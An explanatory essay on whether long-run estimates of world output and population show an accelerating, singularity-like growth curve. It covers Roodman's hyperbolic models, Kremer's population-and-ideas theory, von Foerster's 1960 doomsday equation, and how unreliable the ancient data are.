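# Do long-run growth data show that a technological singularity is underway?

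## What would a singularity look like in growth data?

A technological singularity is a lasting and very large rise in the pace of technical and economic change. Most people who expect one expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, described it in economic terms as rapid growth in computing and AI crossing some boundary, after which economic growth accelerates sharply. If such a change were underway, it should show up in the statistics, and researchers have looked for it in estimates of world output, population and energy use that go back thousands of years. Some see a single accelerating curve that leads to an explosion of growth this century. Others see a few separate jumps, a one-time gain from fossil fuels, or a curve that began to level off around 1960.

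"Singularity" also has a narrower, mathematical meaning. A curve has a finite-time singularity if it goes to infinity at a definite date. An economy could pass through a technological singularity without following such a curve. Even if such a curve fits past data well, it may predict the future badly.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The broadest measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year, and its doubling time is how long it would take to double at that rate. For modest rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage, so output doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth and about 23 years at 3%. The International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises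 its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), so 3% is a fair approximation of current growth.

Four kinds of growth matter here. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity gets bigger. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In doubly exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity's size, and doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years.

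Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis gives equal space to each tenfold increase, and faster-than-exponential growth curves upward. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, also compresses the time axis, so that 1,000, 100 and 10 years before a chosen end date are equally spaced. Hyperbolic growth is a straight line on those axes, but the analyst has to choose the end date first, and a poor choice makes the line curve.

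### The growth law and its date

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, works from a single equation, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had used in 1960 to project an infinite human population on 13 November 2026:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is output, dy/dt is how fast it rises, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace of growth. The exponent B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the size of the economy doubles its percentage growth rate. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on output since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46.

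To find the date of the singularity, look at the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. By the chain rule it changes at the rate −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt. Putting the growth law in place of dy/dt cancels every y and leaves −s·B, a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its starting value, y₀^(−B), and hits zero after y₀^(−B)/(s·B) years. It can be zero only if y is infinite. And because s·y₀^B is simply today's growth rate, the expression reduces to something one can work out on the back of an envelope:

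time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

For growth of 3% a year and B = 0.55, the time to the singularity is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling of output takes 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 61 years in total. Growth rises slowly at first, from 3% to 3.6% after ten years and 6% after thirty. It reaches 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, only in the last six years or so.

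The answer is also sensitive to its inputs. Lowering B to 0.45 gives 74 years, and raising it to 0.65 gives 51. Starting from growth of 2% gives 91 years, and starting from 4% gives 45. Roodman's median date, 2047, is much earlier than the simple formula suggests because world growth in recent decades has been slower than his fitted model predicts.

If B is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no date for a singularity. Output keeps doubling every 23 years, so it eventually passes any level but is finite in every year. The economist Robert Solow, whom Roodman quotes, distinguished this from saying that a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that any positive power, however small, is enough to produce a singularity. At 3% growth, a B of 0.01 puts it about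 3,300 years away. No historical series could distinguish that economy from one with B at exactly zero, so the useful question is whether the data show B well above zero, and over what period.

Any forecast of this kind can be checked by recalculating it in later years. If growth is hyperbolic, the time left should shrink by one year every year. If growth instead stays at 3%, the formula with B = 0.55 gives 61 years in both 2026 and 2036. The predicted date would then have moved back by ten years, a sign that growth has stopped following the curve.

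### Faster than exponential, with no singularity

Under the growth law above, any quantity that grows faster than exponentially reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on the equation's particular form and doesn't hold for all faster-than-exponential growth. Ord writes about the capability of AI systems, which he calls A, but the mathematics applies to any growing quantity.

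He starts from a general rule, dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is positive at every level, and asks how long A needs to climb from its starting level to infinity. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all those times gives the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If the total is finite there is a singularity, and if the total grows without limit there is none. His main example is

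dA/dt = A·log A

The growth rate here is log A. It rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time A takes to grow is given by the integral of 1/(A·log A), which is log(log A). This also has no upper limit, so A does not reach infinity in finite time. The solution is doubly exponential: A(t) = A₀^(e^t). If A starts at 10, it squares about every 0.69 units of time, reaching 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

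In their work on AI and economic growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They note that writers who predict a date for "the singularity" differ over which type they mean.

Only a narrow range of simple formulas produces growth of the in-between kind. Squaring the logarithm, to get A·(log A)^2, is enough to bring the singularity back. Ord thinks A·log A is plausible where the two factors have separate origins, for instance if A counts researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. He argues that the range becomes far wider once one allows for the time each round of AI improvement takes.

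Growth data are hard to interpret in practice because the curves look alike for a long time. In this example, four quantities start at 100, and each initially grows by 3% a year. The hyperbola has B = 0.55, and the doubly exponential curve's growth rate initially rises at the same pace as the hyperbola's.

| Years from start | Linear | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
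| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 160 | 182 | 204 | 207 |
| 40 | 220 | 332 | 547 | 711 |
| 60 | 280 | 605 | 2,165 | 433,000 |
| 70 | 310 | 817 | 5,208 | no value |

After twenty years, the curve with a singularity is less than 2% above the curve without one, a gap well within the error of most historical estimates. Rising growth rates don't settle the matter either. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If its growth rate keeps rising by equal steps, the quantity stays finite at every date, even though its growth looks explosive. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Such measurements can still be evidence for one, but the exact date of a predicted singularity comes mostly from the choice of equation.

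### What an infinite date means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual reading is that the model stops matching reality some time before the predicted date. Johansen and Sornette write that "singularities are always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" and take them as signs of a coming change of regime.

Roodman suggests the equation might fail because its calculus treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. This alone rules out infinite output, though output could still become very large. The equation also omits the energy and natural resources that production uses up. It holds fixed how people divide output between consumption and investment, but they would surely change that split if growth reached 50% a year.

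What happens after growth stops following the curve depends on which limit it reaches first. Ord distinguishes a ceiling on the quantity itself, which flattens the curve into a plateau, from a ceiling on its growth rate, which turns it into a very fast exponential. In Roodman's simulation of a booming economy that depletes its natural resources, the takeoff ends in collapse. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is a sign that the curve must fail, but it doesn't indicate which of these outcomes would follow.

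A hyperbola could still describe growth well for a while before it fails, just as an exponential describes the early growth of a bacterial population well even though that growth has to end. Ord adds that a short time near the end might cover a very large range of levels, so a model that fails before its singularity could still have described most of the rise accurately.

### Three claims that need different evidence

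People arguing about growth and the singularity often conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that growth accelerated in the past, that it is accelerating now, and that AI will make it accelerate.

Past acceleration is the easiest claim to support. It requires doubling times to have shortened over the centuries by more than errors in the estimates could explain. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* puts the doubling time of world output at about 100,000 years in the distant past and a few decades today, a difference so large that it would remain even if the estimates for prehistory were very wrong. But this compares only the two ends of the record, and a few sudden jumps between long periods of steady growth would give the same endpoints. To show that growth followed a hyperbola, growth rates would have to rise throughout as roughly the same power of the economy's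 size.

Ancient data cannot establish that the singularity has already arrived, because that is a claim about the present. The evidence would have to be a growth rate that has risen in recent years and stayed up, after allowing for recoveries from recessions. World output can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with new technology, such as faster population growth or poor countries adopting methods that rich ones already use. A stricter test is therefore frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the most technically advanced economies. Halperin finds that in the United States this has held at about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the web. A new acceleration would have to appear as a lasting departure from that rate. It might be slow to appear, because on the B = 0.55 curve world growth rises by only 0.6 percentage points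 in the first decade, and an ordinary recession changes it by more than that.

The forecast about AI rests on a mechanism, and past output figures are only indirect evidence about it. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) describes a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, because richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could replace human workers might restore the loop, since an economy can use extra output to build more machines. Historical data support this argument if they show that the loop once worked. The argument also needs separate evidence that AI can replace people across most of production and research, and that adding more AI raises the growth rate of productivity rather than only raising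 its level once.

Even then, output need not follow a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The economic models surveyed in Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* allow for a lower growth rate, a permanently higher one, and explosions of both Type I and Type II. If world growth jumped from 3% to 30% a year and stayed there, output would double in under three years, which would be a technological singularity by any ordinary standard. In the data, it would appear as exponential growth, a steeper straight line on the chart, with B back at zero.

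## How do we know output and population thousands of years ago?

Regular censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became common only in the nineteenth. For earlier dates, researchers estimate population and average output per person, then multiply the two to get GWP. Average output per person equals average income per person, and the long series express it in dollars of constant purchasing power, usually 1990 dollars.

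### Counting people

The oldest population figures in common use come from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. He multiplied a plausible density by the area people lived in. For 300,000 BCE he used 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres, which gives 1 million people. He put the population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE.

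Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) switches to more recent estimates for prehistory, but these may be no better. Roodman points out that one, based on genetic evidence, measures only the breeding population from which modern humans descend. Another seems to contain an arithmetic error, since its stated density and area give 9.65 million people but the published total is 0.5 million. He therefore keeps Deevey's figures for his million-year series, but his preferred analysis starts in 10,000 BCE.

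From that date until 1400 CE he uses the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. They wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, tried to work out where the figures came from. Sometimes McEvedy and Jones started from the first census and worked backwards. Where they had no evidence for a country, they often gave it the same growth rate as places they thought were similar, and 35% of countries have an identical rate between the years 1 and 1000. For dates before 1500, they tended to base their estimates on how many people an economy of a given type could feed. Their estimate for Austria rises by exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800.

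McEvedy and Jones defended their estimate of world population in 1 CE partly by saying that it fitted better "on the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes" population growth. The estimate therefore can't be independent evidence that population followed such a curve.

Roodman finds that published world figures for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. But later authors copied and adjusted earlier figures, so this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, remarks that it doesn't mean "the estimates are correct—just that they are the same". The one outlier he found is a population estimate for around 5000 BCE that is eight times the usual figure.

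### From population to output

For income, almost everyone relies on the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated output per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and a growing number of later dates. Roodman takes Maddison's world averages as fixed points, with some revisions for Western Europe. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he assumes $400 per person a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. GWP in 10,000 BCE is then 4 million people times $400, or $1.6 billion.

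Between the fixed points, he assumes that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. By 1000 BCE, for example, population had grown from 4 million to 50 million, which is 68% of the way to the 168 million of 1 CE on a logarithmic scale. He therefore puts income 68% of the way from $400 to $467, also on a logarithmic scale, at $444. Multiplying by 50 million people gives a GWP of $22.2 billion.

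| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | 0.125 | 400 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22.2 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

In this series, population rises 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while income per person rises by an assumed 17%. The growth in ancient output therefore comes almost entirely from the population estimates.

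The standard justification for assuming low and nearly flat income, named after Thomas Malthus, is that before industry, better techniques for producing food led to more people rather than richer ones. There is also some physical evidence for the assumption. De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014 Equitable Growth reprint, with added text) cites studies of skeletons in which pre-industrial men average about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today, with no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age. This supports the claim that people were poor, but we can't use it to determine whether average income was $400 or $500.

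### De Long's alternative

De Long's series also begins in 1 million BCE and has nearly the same population figures, but he estimates ancient incomes from population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, population grew faster when world income was higher. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth corresponded to $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumes the same relationship held in earlier times.

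De Long then makes a second adjustment, for new goods. By his estimate, three-quarters of world spending today goes on things that didn't exist in 1800, so a person limited to the goods of 1800 would have a quarter of the choice. In some economic models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of goods available. On that basis, he multiplies growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, which he says he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Because he states everything in 1990 dollars, the adjustment lowers his estimates for the past. Income per person in 1 CE drops from $404 to $109, and the increase in GWP between 1 CE and 2000 goes from about 560-fold to about 2,200-fold. He publishes the series with and without this adjustment.

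Roodman accepts neither step. He doubts that a relationship from the period when economies were escaping the Malthusian trap holds for the millennia they spent in it. He also argues that if new goods count after 1800, they should count before then too, since quality and variety also improved between 800 and 1800. He can't measure that earlier improvement, so he leaves new goods out of his series for all periods.

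The two methods can disagree even on the direction of change. In Maddison's figures, world income per person falls from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. De Long's unadjusted figures rise from $404 to $494 over the first period, then only to $512 over the second. The disagreement is larger for the years from 1000 to 1300. De Long's income figure falls by a third, from $494 to $331, because population growth slowed, while Roodman's rises from $453 to $551 because population was larger. Over those three centuries, world output shrinks by 9% in De Long's series and grows by 65% in Roodman's.

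Roodman's rule also goes wrong after the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose once the plague had left fewer people to share the land, but his rule ties income to population, so his estimate of world income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

These disagreements would be larger if the series didn't share a source. De Long took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, who relied on McEvedy and Jones for the period after 10,000 BCE. Maddison also draws heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the background notes to *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the long-term future. Guinnane finds that Maddison changed only 23% of McEvedy and Jones's country figures for the year 1000.

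### Newer evidence

In *A. Maddison*, a 2009 review in Connections, the economic historian Gregory Clark called all of Maddison's income figures for the years before 1820 "fictions". De Long describes the kind of assumption Clark had in mind. Maddison preferred to assume that, from 1500 to 1820, income stayed constant in Asia and Africa and grew by 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

Economic historians have since replaced some of these assumptions with evidence. The French series that Roodman uses is well documented from 1280 by wage and price records, including accounts of work on Chartres Cathedral. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work at the University of Groningen, collects such studies. Its latest release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. According to Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project*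 (2024), it includes estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and these show that some places grew earlier but the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820. Growth first increases earlier in Roodman's series, where output grows by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, up from 0.08% in the previous fifteen centuries, largely because population grew faster.

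The new release hasn't replaced the old world totals for early dates. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, still combines it with Maddison's own 2010 figures to get back to 1 CE. Estimates for some ancient societies are higher than the world averages in the table. Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, an extract from a paper by Emanuele Felice, gives about $700 per person for the Roman Empire and $600 for ancient Mesopotamia. Even if the whole world had been as rich as Rome in 1 CE, average output growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE would rise only from 0.039% to 0.043% a year. Errors in population can be much larger.

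### How large the errors could be

Roodman takes margins of error from HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate modellers use. They are ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. HYDE's compilers don't state how likely the true value is to fall within these margins, and the last can't be literal, since its lower bound is zero people. Taken at face value, the margin for 1 CE runs from 42 million to 294 million people. Roodman uses these margins to give the most ancient observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

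An error at the far end of the record makes surprisingly little difference to average growth, because it is spread over 10,000 years. Suppose the true population in 10,000 BCE was half or double the usual 4 million:

| Population in 10,000 BCE | Increase by 1 CE | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 84-fold | 0.044% | 1,560 years |
| 4 million | 42-fold | 0.037% | 1,850 years |
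| 8 million | 21-fold | 0.030% | 2,280 years |

Since 1820, population has grown by about 1% a year, more than twenty times as fast as any of these.

An error in the population estimate for 1 CE matters far more, because it changes the growth rates both before and after that date. With the standard estimate of 168 million people, growth speeds up from 0.037% a year before 1 CE to 0.064% a year between 1 CE and 1500. If the true population was 252 million, 50% higher, growth instead slows from 0.041% to 0.037%. The acceleration disappears at about 237 million, 41% above the standard estimate and well within the ±75% margin.

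As a check, Roodman raised all his output figures by amounts that depend on their margins of error, making the oldest 2.7 times as large, and then lowered them in the same way. His estimate of the scale effect B rose from 0.55 to 0.62 with the higher figures and fell to 0.49 with the lower ones. Switching to De Long's series also lowered it, by 0.08. These changes are small, but raising or lowering all the ancient figures together doesn't test how the estimate would change if only the figure for 1 CE were wrong.

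### Can the figures carry the argument?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel calls most pre-modern growth data "extremely unreliable." He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE, which Roodman also uses, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he objects to the claim that this continued a trend thousands of years old, because the numbers that would show such a trend are mostly guesses. He also looked at archaeological datasets, which he considers better grounded, and found them weakly in tension with that claim.

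The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a long reply to the essay, largely concedes that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are unreliable. He thinks the population estimate for 1 CE could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would invalidate any comparison of growth before and after that date. He doesn't trust the archaeological data either. Some of it consists of population estimates based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and he doubts that this method works when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. But he thinks the acceleration over longer periods is obvious without either source, as is the acceleration since 1500, where the data are better. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reaches a similar view from De Long's series, and disputes about population before 10,000 BCE don't seem to affect its conclusions.

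Arithmetic supports Christiano on the longer periods. Between 1500 and 1820, population grew by 0.27% a year. At that rate, two people in about 5600 BCE would have grown to the 438 million alive in 1500, but people had settled every continent except Antarctica thousands of years before 5600 BCE. Average growth before 1500 must therefore have been much slower than growth afterwards, even if the estimates are poor. We can't tell from this when the change began. Without a dependable figure for 1 CE, we can calculate only one average for the period from 10,000 BCE to 1500, about 0.04% a year, which is consistent with either a gradual acceleration or a late jump.

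## Does a single accelerating curve fit the whole record?

If one law governed growth from the first farmers to the present, we could use it to fill gaps in the early record and to project future growth. Several researchers have fitted such a law to estimates of population or output. The best-known early attempt predicted a singularity on a date that has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) contrasted people with fruit flies in a milk bottle and bacteria in a dish, which multiply more slowly as they get crowded until their numbers level off. They suspected that people were different because they can communicate and so form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect playing a two-player game against nature. A bigger coalition may play that game better, so the three researchers let the human growth rate rise with population instead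 of falling.

To test the idea they gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that looked like copies of another. The best-fitting curve was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is world population and t is the year. This is the hyperbolic growth law with a scale effect B of about 1.01, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the singularity. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

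Von Foerster's doomsday date, 13 November 2026, had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that naming a day was a joke and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Other jokes in the paper are that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

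Here is how the formula compares with later estimates of world population:

| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 2,792 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,033 | 5,333 |
| 2019 | 23,219 | 7,620 |

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compiled the estimates up to 1990 from McEvedy and Jones and the United Nations. The last estimate is Roodman's. The 7% error applies only to the estimates that von Foerster and his colleagues had in 1960. McEvedy and Jones later estimated a population for 1 CE that was nearly 80% above the curve.

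The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also finds that it held until the 1990s. But population growth had departed from the formula well before then. The formula implied that average growth would rise from 1.6% a year in the 1960s to 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s, while in Kremer's figures it fell from 2.0% to 1.9% and then 1.8%. Population was some 10% above the curve in 1970, so the curve took another twenty years or so to catch up, and the two matched closely in the early 1990s only because they were crossing.

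The formula gives a population of 205 billion for the start of 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion. Its error band extends to 2032, but a singularity by then would require the population to be growing by about 18% a year now. According to Roodman, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Von Foerster probably didn't believe the prediction. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes the date as tongue in cheek. On this account, von Foerster wanted to show that population growth couldn't continue as it had and that people should act before natural limits stopped it. The 1960 paper does end with a proposal for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady, which would have meant cutting the average family to a little over two children.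 The equation itself has no such mechanism, and Cohen criticizes it for making no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children, as they did.

### Why more people could mean faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a formula and an analogy with games. Kremer derived nearly the same formula from two ideas that economists already used: Malthus's view that the level of technology limits the size of the population, and the view that people create new technology.

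Suppose that output Y depends on technology A and population p, with the amount of land fixed:

Y = A·p^α

The exponent α is below 1, because adding workers to the same land brings diminishing returns. Income per person is Y/p, or A·p^(α−1), so it falls as population grows. If people have more surviving children whenever income is above some subsistence level, and fewer when it is below, population settles at the size that brings income back to that level. Writing ȳ for subsistence income, this size is

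p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, who are no richer than before.

The other half of the argument concerns inventions, which, unlike land, any number of people can use at once. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, so twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast. The growth rate of A is then g·p, where g is research productivity per person.

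Now put the two halves together. The Malthusian equation makes population grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Technology grows at the rate g·p. So

growth rate of population = [g/(1−α)]·p

which is the hyperbolic law with B equal to 1. This is the loop of people, ideas and output that Davidson describes, and each round is faster than the last. None of this implies that populous countries should be richer than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire but can use inventions from everywhere.

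The value of B depends on how hard it is to find new ideas. In the simple version, each invention improves technology by a constant percentage, and B is 1. If each invention instead adds a constant absolute amount, later inventions bring smaller percentage gains, and population growth is proportional to p^α. With α at two-thirds, B falls to 0.67. Growth still accelerates, so the loop can continue even as ideas become harder to find, at least up to a point.

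Kremer also considers whether technology could have accelerated by feeding on itself, regardless of population size. He calculates that to match the population record, its growth rate would have had to rise eightfold each time the level of technology doubled. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, but it didn't keep rising at such a pace in the twentieth. Modern data also fit Kremer's simple model poorly. He quotes the economist Charles Jones, who objected that productivity growth after the Second World War was constant or declining while population kept rising. Kremer replies that the version of the model in which new ideas get harder to find can accommodate this.

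Kremer's fuller model also predicts that the population explosion will end. Population can't adjust instantly, so once technology improves fast enough, population growth can't keep up and incomes rise. Based on studies of fertility, Kremer assumes that population growth increases with income among the poor and decreases with income among the rich. Rising incomes eventually slow population growth, without famine or environmental collapse. This slowdown had already begun by 1993, so the model explains it after the fact.

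### Growth against population since one million BCE

A chart of population growth against population is an easy way to test Kremer's simple model. It should show a straight line through zero if the model is right, and no slope if technology improved at a pace unrelated to population.

Kremer ran this regression on 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.03, and the line did pass close to zero. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but much of that figure comes from the steep modern rise. When he gave longer periods more weight, because wars and plagues average out over them, the slope hardly changed but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. The slope also barely changed when he used only data after 200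 BCE.

He then estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it at 1. The weighted estimate for the whole period was 1.03. When he ended the data in 1960 or dropped the weights, the estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43.

Kremer points out that two quantities don't give such a result merely because both rise. Population and its growth rate both rose ever faster, whereas the calendar year, which rises steadily, explains almost nothing. He concedes that a variable that grew exponentially with time could do as well as population, but few obvious economic candidates grew that way.

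The quality of the data is a more serious problem. Kremer argues that random errors would bias the data against his finding. If the estimate for some date is too low, growth just after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Similarly, he argues that if McEvedy and Jones filled gaps by assuming constant growth, they would have hidden an acceleration. Both arguments are reasonable for errors scattered through the series, but they are less reassuring about one large error at an important date, such as 1 CE.

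Whether the relationship is statistically significant also depends on where he ends the sample. Without weights, population is a significant predictor by 4000 BCE, but loses significance as the Roman Empire declines and again after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. With weights, it is significant for every end date after 4000 BCE. A single curve therefore fits the long-run averages much better than any particular few centuries.

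### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions instead of tracking world population over time. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, the ice caps melted and the sea flooded land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island, near Tasmania, then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If people are the source of ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people, should have advanced further in that time.

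By 1500, technology in the five regions ranked in exact order of land area, with the largest region the most advanced. The Old World came first. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians lacked both and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order by chance 1 time in 24, and all five would do so 1 time in 120.

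Kremer also calculated how dense each population should have become. He assumed all the regions started with the same density and equally good land, then set the strength of the effect to match the Old World's density in 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
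| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not calculated |

The equation gives roughly the right figures for Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual one. Matching the Old World also requires growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points for each extra billion people, more than six times the slope in Kremer's regression. The Old World's population of 407 million would then have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity in the 1570s. Actual world growth in the sixteenth century was about 0.25% a year. Kremer suggests that poor estimates for 10,000 BCE or differences in land quality might explain the mismatch, but he acknowledges that the equation may be too simple.

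The ranking is still good evidence that small, isolated populations develop less technology than large, connected ones, although it covers only five regions, which differed in more than size. It is weak evidence about whether B is 1 or whether B stayed constant for 12,000 years.

### Adding chance to the curve

Both of these studies fit a smooth curve and treat departures from it as separate errors. In a growing economy, accidents have lasting effects. A plague makes the economy smaller, which under the hyperbolic law also makes its later growth slower, and an early invention does the reverse. Roodman built a model in which chance enters at every moment and its effects accumulate. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. The model is a single equation:

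dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is gross world product, and dY is its change over a very short time, dt. The first term, s·Y^(1+B), is the hyperbolic law: people reinvest part of output, and B measures how much a larger economy gains from this. The second term is a constant rate of loss when δ is negative, as it is in Roodman's estimates, because tools wear out and people forget skills. The last term represents chance, where dW is one step of a random walk, σ sets the usual size of the shocks, and the square root makes the shocks grow with the economy. Roodman chose the square root largely because it lets him calculate exact probabilities, and he acknowledges that it may misstate how random history has been.

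The equation describes many possible histories. He used the fitted values to simulate twenty of them, each starting in 10,000 BCE. In one, output exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date, projected from 10,000 BCE, was 1527 CE.

Roodman fitted the model by finding the parameter values that make each observation most probable given the one before it. To test this method, he generated 1,000 histories from the fitted equation, sampled each at 36 dates spaced like the real ones, and estimated B from each sample. The estimates centred on the true value, with a spread of 0.05. The method Kremer used to estimate his exponent, applied to the same histories, gave a spread of 0.14 and a slight upward bias. Roodman's method should therefore find the right B if history follows the equation, but this test can't show that history follows it.

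For real output since 10,000 BCE, his estimate of B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which is eleven standard errors from plain exponential growth (B = 0). The median explosion year, calculated from the 2019 level of output, is 2047, and the 95% range for that median is 16 years either way. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

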